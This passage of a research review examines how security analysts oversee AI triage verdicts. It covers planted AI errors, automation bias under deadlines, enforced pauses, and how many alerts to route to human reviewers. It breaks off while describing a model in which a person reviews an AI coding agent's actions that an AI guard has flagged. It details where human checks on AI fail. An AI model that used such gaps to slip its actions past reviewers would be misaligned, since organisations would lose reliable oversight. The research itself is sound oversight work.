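Copying the AI would have been a better way to earn the bonus, on average, than checking its verdicts. Each queue was worth 40 points, and a participant who copied every verdict would have lost five points on the two planted errors and scored 35 in a few minutes. Based on the average rates in the table, the aware group scored about 33 and the control group about 29, and both took most of an hour.

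The pay rule also determined how likely an attack had to be before an analyst should answer "malicious". If the chance that an email is malicious is $p$, answering "malicious" earns $4p$ points on average and answering "not malicious" earns $1 - p$, so the two answers earn the same when $p$ is 20%. If the AI's "not malicious" verdict is right 95% of the time, the chance that the email is malicious is 5%. An analyst therefore needed evidence that raised that chance from 5% to above 20% before contradicting the AI would earn more points on average. In a real SOC, a missed attack can cost far more than four times as much as a false alarm, which might make analysts check harder. But they also get no bonus for finding the one attack in a month of alerts.

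Klein and Feltmate's distinction between losing the ability to recognise targets and demanding more evidence helps here. A standard measure of the ability to tell two things apart is

$$d' = z(\text{attacks caught}) - z(\text{harmless emails called malicious})$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve. For emails that the AI called "not malicious", $d'$ comes to about 1.3 for the control group and 1.2 for the aware group. These are rough figures, calculated from group averages. They suggest that the analysts could still tell malicious emails from harmless ones almost as well, but wanted more evidence before saying so. The same caution cut their false alarms on these emails from 35% to 14%, which is a real benefit.

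The order of the emails may explain part of the difference. The planted miss was the only malicious email among the last 20 that the aware group saw, and people miss targets more often when targets are rare. The blind group saw the same order without verdicts, so its results would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdict. Bono does not report how many planted misses the blind group caught.

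### Studies without wrong answers

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the most widely advertised study of AI in the SOC, reports that analysts using AI completed investigations 45–61% faster and with 22–29% higher accuracy. The Alliance, an industry association, randomly assigned 148 people with SOC or incident response experience to use either Dropzone AI's product or ordinary monitoring tools. Everyone investigated the same two alerts, one about access to a cloud storage bucket and one about failed logins. According to Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*, the storage alert took 58 minutes with AI and 105 without, and the login alert took 30 minutes with AI and 78 without.

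The accuracy figures are less certain. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) counts an answer as accurate if the participant correctly decided whether the case needed further action. It gives 97% with AI against 68% without for the storage alert (a gap of 29 percentage points), and 85% against 63% for the logins (22 points). The press release, Cloud Security Alliance (2025), swaps the two gaps between the alerts. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives 86% and 81% for the people working without AI, which would shrink the gaps to 11 and 4 points. The AI group was more accurate in all three sources, but the size of its advantage is in doubt.

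None of these accounts mentions a case in which the AI was wrong. Virtualization Review quotes the Alliance as saying that humans were needed to "validate a malicious finding", and Dropzone AI says both alerts had already passed initial triage. If the AI's finding was right both times, a participant who copied it would have scored 100%. In that case, the study measures how much correct help improves analysts' work and cannot show whether they would notice incorrect help.

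The confidence ratings cannot reveal whether the AI group relied on the tool too much, because they were nearly the same in both groups despite a large difference in accuracy. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, although the people without AI were wrong about a third of the time, according to the Alliance's own figures. Virtualization Review argues from these similar ratings that the AI group was not relying on the tool too much.

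The Alliance says Dropzone AI had no influence on the content of its research, while Dropzone AI says it commissioned the study. Of the participants who used the product, 94% viewed AI in security more positively afterwards, but they had no reason to become warier if they had only seen the product give correct answers.

A field study, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), leaves the same question open. Over 14 months in a university SOC staffed mostly by students, two doctoral researchers worked shifts as analysts and built an AI assistant that gathers evidence and drafts reports but cannot change any system. For the last four months, other analysts could use it on real tickets, and they reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. The assistant may have been good and the analysts careful, or the analysts may have approved whatever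 it wrote. The researchers planted no errors, so it is impossible to tell which from the reuse rate.

People find AI errors when finding them is the task. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), Google analysts compared AI-written and human-written summaries of the same incident, with the case file open. They made 211 comparisons, taking a median of about three and a half minutes each, and reported that the AI summary left out important details in 35% of them and stated something false in 42%. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is long out of date, so those rates are weak evidence about current systems. There was also no complete list of the errors, so the number the analysts missed is unknown.

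### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

An explanation should let an analyst see where the AI's reasoning goes wrong. The explanations in Microsoft's trial did not do this reliably, because every planted verdict came with a plausible one.

The form of the explanation may affect whether analysts catch the AI's mistakes. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested four displays on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each display. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

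| Display | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) | Decisions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence bar with optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

The third display showed, for example, that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address were not on a list of known threats. This gave the analyst something to check, but it took more time and effort. Participants read the short written reasons fastest, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

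Rajhans did not test a display without an explanation, so the results rank the four designs but don't show that any of them works better than the AI's verdict alone. The paper also doesn't separate alerts the AI got right from those it got wrong. Its "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, not whether they trusted it at the right times.

Confidence scores have a further problem, which is that analysts have to know what level of confidence calls for action. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, derive the level from the costs of the two errors. Escalating is worthwhile when the chance $p$ of an attack exceeds

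$$t^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

where $C_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ is the cost of a missed attack. With costs of 1 and 4, this gives the 20% in Bono's pay rule. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. An alert with a 12% chance of being an attack should then go to an investigator, though many people would read "12% likely malicious" as an all-clear.

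Chowdhury and Tanvir report that badly matched confidence displays cause more missed attacks, but their published results come only from a simulation. They simulated the misled analyst as a rule that escalates only above 70%, and the well-informed analyst as a rule that escalates above 9%. The first rule is almost certain to miss more attacks because its threshold is so much higher. They have also designed a study with people.

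Showing the evidence itself may work better than describing it. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts used the assistant more after it began attaching a screenshot of each lookup, and concluded that analysts adopt tools whose work they can easily verify. Greater use doesn't show that analysts did verify the work, and the screenshots could also have reassured people who never opened them.

### How often is AI triage wrong?

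Analysts' oversights matter less if the AI makes few mistakes. Published error rates from 2026 differ enormously.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 1,247 alerts from a replay of four days of recorded activity on a company network. Of these alerts, 225 belonged to attacks. Each system could search the logs before dismissing or escalating an alert. Five systems built on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, each organised the AI's reasoning in a different common way and missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. The researchers' own design, AIDA, missed 3.1% with the same model. It uses separate AI agents to investigate, challenge the conclusion and make the final decision.

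*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested Amazon's investigation agent on 794 simulated cases based on past incidents and compared it with Amazon's estimates for experienced human analysts. The false-alarm rates for the first three systems in the table are calculated from the counts and scores that Tsegai and colleagues published.

| System | Attacks missed | Benign alerts escalated |
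|---|---|---|
| Best of the five common methods | 40% | about 0.1% |
| Worst of the five common methods | 70% | about 7% |
| AIDA | 3.1% | about 1% |
| Amazon's agent | 2.9% | 27% |
| Human analysts, Amazon's estimate | 10–15% | 20–30% |

The last row comes from operational data, so the humans and the agent did not judge the same cases. About 60% of Amazon's test cases were attacks, which also makes the agent look better than it is. If one alert in 10,000 were an attack, an agent with these rates would escalate about 2,700 false alarms for every real attack.

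AIDA's test was unusually easy in one respect, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts were web-server errors of two types, and no benign alert in the sample was of either type. A one-line rule that escalated both types would have caught 98% of the attacks with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. AIDA's result is therefore less impressive, and the failures of the common methods are more worrying, because they missed at least 40% of the attacks and this rule would have caught most of those. AIDA also missed all three alerts from one rarer kind of attack, although three are too few to judge by.

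The AI missed many of the attacks because it searched the logs, found nothing and treated the empty result as a sign that the alert was benign. One common method dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Across the five methods, dismissals after empty searches made up about a fifth of all dismissals but contained 35% of the missed attacks. An analyst with time to check only some of the benign verdicts could start with the ones that followed empty searches. Asking the AI to check its own work was not a good replacement for an analyst's review. One method's self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

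### Should anyone review benign verdicts?

Bono concludes that people should not review emails the AI judges benign. Microsoft's product already closes these emails without review. He argues that analysts mostly agree with the benign verdicts, so checking them takes time and adds little protection. Most of the productivity gain in the trial depends on skipping this review. By his calculation, analysts who see only the flagged emails find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group if the AI makes no mistakes. The figure falls to 3.1 times if a fifth of emails are malicious, the AI misses one in five of those, and one in five of its "malicious" verdicts is wrong.

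The same results also support keeping the check. The control group caught 83% of the malicious emails that the AI was supposed to have missed. If seeing the AI's verdict makes the check less effective, the organisation could hide the verdict from analysts. The next table applies the trial's rates to 500 emails, 100 of them malicious. The AI flags 80 of the malicious emails and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones.

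| Arrangement | Malicious emails caught | Harmless emails called malicious | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 82 | 143 | 19 |
| Analysts review everything and see the verdicts | 81 | 64 | 17 |
| Analysts review only flagged emails | 70 | 11 | 4 |
| Analysts review flagged emails with verdicts and the rest without | 87 | 144 | 20 |

Closing emails the AI judges benign without having an analyst read them saves about 13 hours compared with showing analysts everything, and lets 11 more malicious emails through. Bono reports no statistically significant loss of protection compared with the control group when the AI makes mistakes at these rates. But if the AI misses 20% of malicious emails and nobody reads those emails, analysts cannot catch more than 80%. The trial may have been too small to confirm the loss.

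Reviewing the unflagged emails without verdicts would catch 17 more malicious emails than leaving them unread, but it would also take about 16 more hours and produce 133 more false alarms. The gain of 17 is probably optimistic, because the planted misses were emails the real AI had recognised as malicious, and the emails the AI misses in practice may well fool people too. Reviewers would also soon learn that nearly everything in the unflagged pile is harmless.

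The answer also depends on how common attacks are. About 12% of the emails in Microsoft's sample were malicious, so the ones the AI didn't flag are worth searching. But if one alert in 10,000 is an attack and the AI misses a fifth of attacks, there is one missed attack in every 50,000 alerts. Reading 50,000 alerts at 2.4 minutes each would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person.

A team in that position could still review a random sample of closed alerts with the AI's verdicts hidden. This would rarely catch an attack, but it might show that the AI is getting worse. CrowdStrike, which sells such systems, warns that an agent's accuracy "will inevitably drift" unless experts keep reviewing its decisions. A team that never reviews closed alerts would learn of the drift only from an attack.

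Tsegai and colleagues propose instead that the AI investigate more before it closes an alert. Their system, AIDA, ran an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. Their results give less support to the idea that a second review catches attacks that the first one missed. AIDA's final judge overruled the investigating agent 31 times, each time clearing a benign alert that the agent would have escalated. In a smaller test, the investigating agent alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system.

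A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning alerts the AI judged benign to be closed unread, reviewed with the verdict visible, or reviewed with it hidden. It would need to include real mistakes by the AI, at the rate they occur in practice, with several for each analyst. It should also give every group the same total hours, because reviewing benign verdicts takes time away from flagged alerts. Closing the benign alerts unread loses little if reviewers who cannot see the verdict still miss most of the AI's real mistakes. If those reviewers catch most of them, the organisation has to decide how many hours it will spend to catch one more attack.

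## What do deadlines and enforced pauses do to decisions?

Time gating means controlling when a person may decide. Organisations set deadlines, which limit how late a decision can be made, because an attacker keeps working while people think. For example, a manager may have five minutes to object before the system disables the clerk's account. Organisations also enforce pauses, which delay the decision, because people sometimes accept the AI's verdict without thinking. The "approve" button might stay locked for 30 seconds, or the software might hide the AI's verdict until the analyst has entered her own.

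Hurried people search less before deciding that nothing is wrong. In most experiments they also follow the AI's mistakes more often, at least when they see its answer before forming their own. The evidence that pauses help is weaker, and they seem to work mainly when people have available information they haven't used yet. The best studies tested pathologists, novices examining luggage X-rays and people recruited online, so they are a better guide to the direction of these effects in a SOC than to their size.

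### What people drop when time runs short

People who decide faster usually make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. It matters which mistakes they make. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) asked 45 novices to look for a gun or a knife in X-ray images of bags, half of which contained one. Some participants had 10 seconds per image and the others had 5. All of them saw the whole image for a fifth of a second and then explored it through a small window they moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of each bag they had looked at.

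When people searching a bag for weapons had 5 seconds instead of 10, their accuracy fell from 90.4% to 83.7%. Missed weapons rose from roughly 5% to 15%, while false alarms rose only from about 13% to 17%. Misses rose more because a searcher can stop as soon as she finds a weapon, but can rule one out only by looking everywhere. The hurried group moved the viewing window faster but still uncovered less of the bag before answering "no threat". An analyst faces the same problem when deciding that an alert is benign. One stolen file may be enough to show that a thief has taken over a clerk's account, but ruling that out means checking the sign-in, the laptop and everything the account did afterwards.

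Hurried people also looked mainly where they expected to find something. In the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. Participants with 10 seconds found weapons equally well in any part of the image, but those with 5 seconds were 4.8 percentage points less accurate when the weapon was outside that quarter. If hurried analysts do the same, an attacker benefits from leaving traces only in the logs that analysts tend to check last.

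When a participant ran out of time, the computer recorded the answer as "no threat", so some of the extra misses may come from people who never answered rather than from people who looked and saw nothing. This rule may also partly explain why hurried participants seemed to want stronger evidence before reporting a weapon. It cannot easily explain why they uncovered less of the harmless bags.

People under time pressure also check automation less. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had participants search for letters in a simulated medical image, with or without a highly reliable automated aid. Time pressure made participants worse at telling whether an image contained a target, but only when they worked without the aid. Participants searched less both when they were hurried and when they had the aid, and the researchers concluded that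 they were following the aid without checking it thoroughly. Participants working with the aid always did worse than the aid alone.

Another way to save time is to hand more of the work to automation. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied people who planned missile strikes by matching missiles to missions and could ask an automated tool for help. Participants asked for help significantly more often when time grew short, but the researchers found no significant change in how they approached the problem.

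These experiments do not show which habit people give up first, because none of them compared searching, checking the AI and considering alternatives in the same people. The evidence that people search less is the most direct, because researchers could observe it.

### Following wrong advice in a hurry

The most informative experiment on AI advice under time pressure is in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024). People recruited online played doctors to sick aliens. For each alien, they had to work out the best of five medicines from a list of symptoms and a set of rules. A second medicine also worked but treated fewer symptoms, and earned half a point. The other three were wrong.

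A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, which gave it an average score of 70%. The second-best recommendations tested whether participants considered alternatives, because a participant could check that the medicine worked and stop there without noticing that another worked better.

In the main experiment, 316 people each worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some had no AI, some saw the AI's advice together with the puzzle, and some gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the advice. A mixed group got one of these three arrangements at random for each puzzle. About half the people in each group saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle. It turned orange and then red but did not stop anyone from continuing, so it was a softer deadline than a response window that closes. Over-reliance is the share of flawed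 AI recommendations (wrong or second-best) that the participant's final answer matched.

| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds, no timer | Seconds, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | | |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixed | 73% | 73% | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

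When people saw the advice first, the timer raised over-reliance from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008), but their average score fell by only three points. The advice was flawed in 40% of puzzles, so the 18-point rise changed about 7 answers in 100, and some of those still earned half a point. A manager who watched only the overall score would hardly notice the effect. It would be even harder to notice in a SOC, where nearly all alerts are benign and the AI is usually right about them.

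Some of the increase in over-reliance may come from participants' own mistakes rather than from the advice. People without AI scored 15 points lower under the timer, and a person who chooses the second-best medicine by herself counts as over-reliant if the AI also recommended it. But over-reliance rose by only 8 points among people who answered before seeing the advice, and they were also in a hurry. This suggests that seeing the advice first caused much of the increase.

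The AI still raised the average score by 11 points without the timer and 23 points with it. Taking the AI away from hurried people because they over-relied on it would have made their decisions worse.

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute shifts with and without the timer. The timer made no significant difference to over-reliance among people who saw the advice first (51% without it, 56% with it), probably because participants kept working fast after a timed shift ended. They averaged 48 seconds per puzzle in their untimed shifts, compared with 76 seconds for people in the main experiment who never saw a timer. The same could happen to analysts who spend part of a shift answering urgent approval requests and then return to alerts that have no deadline.

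### Some people over-rely much more than others

Swaroop and colleagues also split participants into two equal groups by how often they followed flawed advice. A person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with and without the timer. Under the timer, the group that followed flawed advice less often scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI. The group that followed it more often scored higher than people without AI, but not higher than the AI alone.

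Part of this is true by definition, because people who reject flawed advice will tend to score higher. The researchers therefore sorted people by their behaviour in the first ten minutes and compared their scores in the last ten, with much the same result. However, ten minutes is a short time to establish a lasting trait. Questionnaires on personality and on how people think they cope with time pressure did not significantly predict over-reliance, so an organisation could not use them to screen for it and would have to watch how each analyst responds to wrong verdicts.

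The two groups also needed different help. On hard puzzles under the timer, over-reliers in the mixed group scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others did about equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. This comparison was exploratory, but it is a reason not to impose the same pause on everyone.

### Experienced pathologists

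The alien puzzles needed no expertise, and mistakes harmed nobody. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, a routine task for pathologists because some genetic tests need a minimum share. Each person judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown, after which the screen limited what participants could do. The AI was a real system, highly accurate on about half the images and often far from the correct figure on the rest.

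Rosbach and colleagues counted a judgement as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side, matching a wrong AI estimate. Of these switches, 19 happened with the countdown and 19 without it. The AI also led experts from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times. On this measure, it did slightly more harm than good, although it brought the average estimate closer to the truth.

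The chance that a wrong AI overturns a correct expert must be higher than 7%, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. On the other hand, nobody repeated the task without AI, and people's estimates vary from one occasion to the next. An expert could cross the threshold without AI by saying 24% one week and 27% two weeks later.

Time pressure seemed to make the overturned judgements worse. On average, they were 27.8 percentage points from the true value with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues report this difference but did not test it, because there were so few cases. With 19 judgements in each condition and the spread they report, a rough 95% range for the difference runs from errors 4 points smaller under pressure to errors 21 points larger. Pressure may well have increased these errors, but chance could also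 explain the gap.

There is firmer evidence that the experts gave the AI more weight when they were in a hurry. The researchers measured reliance as

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

where $I$ is the expert's estimate alone, $A$ is the AI's estimate and $F$ is the expert's estimate with AI. An expert who said 20% alone, saw the AI's 40% and settled on 30% has a reliance of 0.5. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). This formula has a weakness that the researchers acknowledge, which is that it ignores direction. An expert who moves away from the AI's estimate also gets a score above zero, so if hurried estimates are simply more scattered, measured reliance goes up. A separate model that does take account of direction points the same way, with the AI's weight rising from 0.41 to 0.48 under pressure. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make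 a Right* (2024), from the same group, reports nearly identical reliance figures, but apparently from the same 560 assessments, so it adds no independent support.

Experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI, and those who felt more confident during the AI-assisted round relied on it more.

### Why the results conflict

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2020) found a larger effect of time. The researchers asked 47 people online to predict whether students would pass a course, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. They told participants that the AI was right 85% of the time, then reversed eight of its correct predictions. Participants rejected 48% of these planted mistakes when they had 10 seconds per student, and 67% when they had 25 seconds. The real gain from the 15 extra seconds could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percentage points.

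In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found that participants followed an AI's suggestions more when they had longer to reconsider their first answers. Participants judged spatial puzzles or estimated how many objects they saw. They first answered alone, then had a limited time to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of the time they had before their first answer depended on the task.

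| Experiment | Change in time | Result with less time |
|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | No timer to 60-second timer | Matched flawed advice more often (41% to 59%) |
| Rosbach and colleagues | No limit to 10 seconds | Relied more on the AI (0.48 to 0.54) |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 25 to 10 seconds | Accepted planted mistakes more often (33% to 52%) |
| Rieger and colleagues | 10 to 5 seconds | No sign of greater dependence on the aid |
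| Cao and colleagues | Less time to reconsider | Followed the AI less often |

The order in which people give their own answer and see the AI's probably explains much of this. Changing an answer takes effort, so a person who is short of time tends to keep the one she already has, whether that is the AI's answer, which she saw first, or one of her own that she has just committed to. The pathologists had also answered alone first, but that was two weeks earlier, and they could hardly have remembered 20 estimates. This explanation does not fit Swaroop's experiment, where people who answered first became slightly more over-reliant under the timer, not less. However, that timer covered both the first answer and the reconsideration.

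Whether a deadline helps or harms also depends partly on how often the AI is right about the cases that reach a person. In the luggage experiment, the aid was right 85% of the time and participants working alone were right 88% of the time, so they had little reason to rely on it. When an aid is much better than its user, relying on it makes sense. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller in which operators with plenty of time ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better. Following the AI more often is much more dangerous if an organisation sends people only the cases on which the AI is unsure.

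The studies also differ in whether people had time to check the advice. In the alien study, the AI named the symptom that led to its recommendation, and a participant could look that up in seconds. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that explanations from generative AI improved accuracy, but that time pressure slightly reduced accuracy and led people to rely on the advice when they should not have. A security analyst has a harder job than the participants in the alien study or the luggage screeners, who lost half of their time. A five-minute response window leaves her about a ninth of the median investigation time in Kohgadai's survey. She cannot do the same investigation in that time, so she will probably decide from the AI's summary, which contains only the evidence the AI selected.

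None of these experiments tested security analysts. Microsoft's trial did, but its pay rule rewarded speed in every group, so it cannot show the effect of time pressure. The finding that hurried people search less before saying "nothing here" carries over best, because it follows from the structure of the task rather than anything specific to luggage. The effect of seeing advice first is likely to carry over too, since it appeared with volunteers, and the experienced pathologists also gave the AI more weight under time pressure. The percentages probably do not carry over, because the AI in these experiments was wrong or partly wrong in 15% to more than 40% of cases, which gave participants frequent reminders to be careful. An analyst who sees one wrong verdict in several hundred gets hardly any such reminders.

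### Making people wait

A minimum viewing time is the simplest pause. In the student-prediction experiment, participants could not move on until their 10 or 25 seconds were up, so the longer limit was also a longer enforced wait. We therefore cannot tell whether the improvement from 48% to 67% came from allowing people more time or from making them take it. Afterwards, only 15 of the 47 said they had frequently used all the time available, so the rest had at least sometimes decided early and waited for the next student.

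Rastogi and colleagues then tested a more selective rule on 479 people. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. A second had the same times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. For comparison, a third group had about 18 seconds for every student, a fourth had 10 or 25 seconds at random, and a fifth had 25 seconds and no AI.

The cases in which the AI was both unsure and wrong are the ones where a pause ought to help most.

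| Group | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|
| AI, random time | 36.2% |
| AI, about 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI, 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI, 25 seconds and a low-confidence label | 43.8% |
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |

The extra seconds alone made almost no difference. Adding the label raised accuracy by about 6 points, but no group had the label without the extra time, so the label alone may explain the whole gain. A label adds no delay, so it makes sense for an organisation to try one before it locks any buttons. In the bottom row, people who had the same 25 seconds but never saw the AI's wrong answer did 24 points better than those who saw it, so more time did not undo the effect of the advice.

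The selective pause, which made people wait longer only on doubtful cases, also led those who didn't know the reason for it to disagree with the AI more often on cases where it was confident and usually right. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the long waits made the AI seem worse than it was. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in all four groups with AI.

People can also slow down voluntarily without making better decisions. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, participants who stood to lose money took 40% longer over their first decision and 10% longer to consider the AI's advice than participants without that pressure, yet they used the advice less appropriately and were less accurate. The threat of losing money could have harmed their judgement in other ways, so the extra time may still have helped. Even so, long decision times in a log are poor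 evidence of careful checking.

### Committing to an answer first

If most of the harm comes from seeing wrong advice, delaying the advice makes more sense than delaying the decision. The software can hide the AI's verdict for a fixed time or until the analyst has recorded her own. A fixed delay is weaker because she can spend it waiting for the verdict to appear, whereas recording her own verdict forces her to look at the case.

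In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation over-relied on it less, as Swaroop and colleagues summarise the result. Such designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who do not. If the people who avoid effort are also those who most need help, the designs help them less. This difference was not significant in the alien experiments, which Buçinca and Gajos also worked on.

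In the alien experiment, answering first made no significant difference without the timer. With the timer, it cut over-reliance from 59% to 44% but lengthened each puzzle from 41 to 55 seconds. Taking a third longer per case means people get through fewer cases, so the overall benefit depends on what happens to the cases they don't reach.

By a rough calculation from the table's averages, a hurried person who sees the AI's advice first gets through about 88 puzzles an hour. The advice is flawed in 35 of them, and she avoids the flawed answer in 14. If she has to answer before seeing the advice, she gets through about 65 puzzles an hour, 26 of them with flawed advice, and avoids the flawed answer in 15. If a SOC has enough analysts to read every alert either way, answering first would catch more of the AI's mistakes. If unread alerts keep the AI's verdict, answering first catches about as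 many mistakes but leaves more alerts unread.

The extra time may be smaller in some kinds of work. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the same two arrangements for people reading X-rays, who either saw the AI's findings along with the image or recorded their own diagnosis first. Swaroop and colleagues report that the time readers spent did not differ. Citing the same study, they also warn that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to the AI afterwards. This is a drawback when the AI is right and the expert is wrong.

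Analysts are likely to resent these pauses, especially on a type of false alarm they have correctly closed many times. They can switch to another task while a locked button counts down. If they have to enter a verdict before seeing the AI's, they can click "benign" every time and wait to see whether the AI's differs. A pause is easier to justify on rare and consequential decisions. A thirty-second pause takes more than four hours of staff time across 500 alerts, but ten minutes across 20 containment requests.

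The risk of an enforced pause also depends on which button the software locks. An attacker keeps access while an analyst waits to approve a containment action, whereas waiting to close an alert as benign only takes up the analyst's time. A pause before closing is therefore less risky, and it slows the decision that hurried people are most likely to get wrong. How long a response window should be is a separate question, which depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

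### Does a pause help when there is nothing new to look at?

Extra time can help an analyst in two ways. She can find more evidence, or she can make better use of the evidence she already has. Rastogi and colleagues describe a biased decision with a formula that separates the two. In a simplified form,

$$\text{odds of an attack} = \text{prior odds} \times (\text{AI ratio})^{\beta} \times \text{evidence ratio}$$

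Each ratio compares how often a finding occurs in attacks with how often it occurs in benign events. The analyst gives the AI's verdict its proper weight if $\beta$ is 1 and too much weight if $\beta$ is greater than 1.

Suppose one in ten alerts of a certain kind is an attack, so the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 9. The AI labels 20% of attacks and 90% of benign events "benign", so the likelihood ratio for that verdict is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The logs also contain a type of file transfer that is 30 times as common in attacks as in benign events.

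| What the analyst does | Chance of an attack, in her judgement |
|---|---|
| Finds the transfer, weighs the AI properly ($\beta = 1$) | 43% |
| Finds the transfer, over-weighs the AI ($\beta = 2$) | 14% |
| Does not search, weighs the AI properly | 2.4% |

With Chowdhury and Tanvir's 9% threshold, she would escalate in the top two rows, even though she trusts the AI too much in one of them. In the last row she closes the alert, which is the right decision given what she knows. Spending longer on the same information would not change it. In this example, a deadline that stops her from searching does more harm than a strong bias towards the AI.

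A pause would help the analyst in the middle row if it made her reconsider how far to trust the verdict. It would help the one in the last row only if she could use the time to open the logs. The student-prediction experiment fits this account, at least in its first version, where all ten facts were on the screen and 10 seconds was too short to weigh them, so more time let participants use evidence they already had. Cao and colleagues found that people with longer to reconsider moved towards the AI's suggestion. Waiting may also move a manager towards the AI's suggestion if she can see only its summary, because she has nothing else to think about.

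A pause sometimes helps a manager remember that the clerk is travelling, or notice that she was about to isolate the wrong machine. Another alert may also give her new evidence while she waits, but only because the attack has gone further. If an organisation wants a 30-second pause to improve approvals, it should put something on the screen that takes 30 seconds to check, such as the original sign-in records and what the account did next.

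## How many decisions should be sent to a person?

Sending more decisions to a person can mean stopping fewer attacks, because each extra decision leaves less time and care for the others. Suppose an AI system ranks a day's events by risk and sends the riskiest to one analyst. One of the events is an attack. The table uses invented percentages to show the trade-off.

| Requests a day | Minutes for each in an eight-hour day | Attack is among them | Analyst recognises it if she sees it | Attack caught |
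|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| 100 | 5 | 90% | 75% | 68% |
| 500 | 1 | 99% | 40% | 40% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Going from 20 requests to 100 makes the attack 29% more likely to reach the analyst and makes her 17% less likely to recognise it, so her overall chance of catching it rises. Going from 100 to 500 lowers that overall chance, because the attack is only 10% more likely to reach her and she is 47% less likely to recognise it. The chance that the attack reaches her grows more slowly with each batch because the AI system sends the cases it rates most suspicious first.

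Extra requests also make the others wait longer. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, treats requests as a queue and concludes that an organisation cannot set its escalation rule separately from its staffing. Suppose an analyst needs 20 minutes per request on average and two requests arrive each hour. The standard formula for random arrivals gives an average wait of 40 minutes before she starts on a request. If 2.5 arrive each hour, the average wait is 100 minutes. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts this delay among the downsides of a review. In its model, a reviewer should check an item only if the risk exceeds a threshold, and should spend longer on riskier items.

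### A reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts the trade-off into a formula. The reviewer in this model approves actions by an AI coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a computer. An AI guard scores each proposed action for risk from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead without review, and the rest go to the reviewer. The chance that she recognises a dangerous one is

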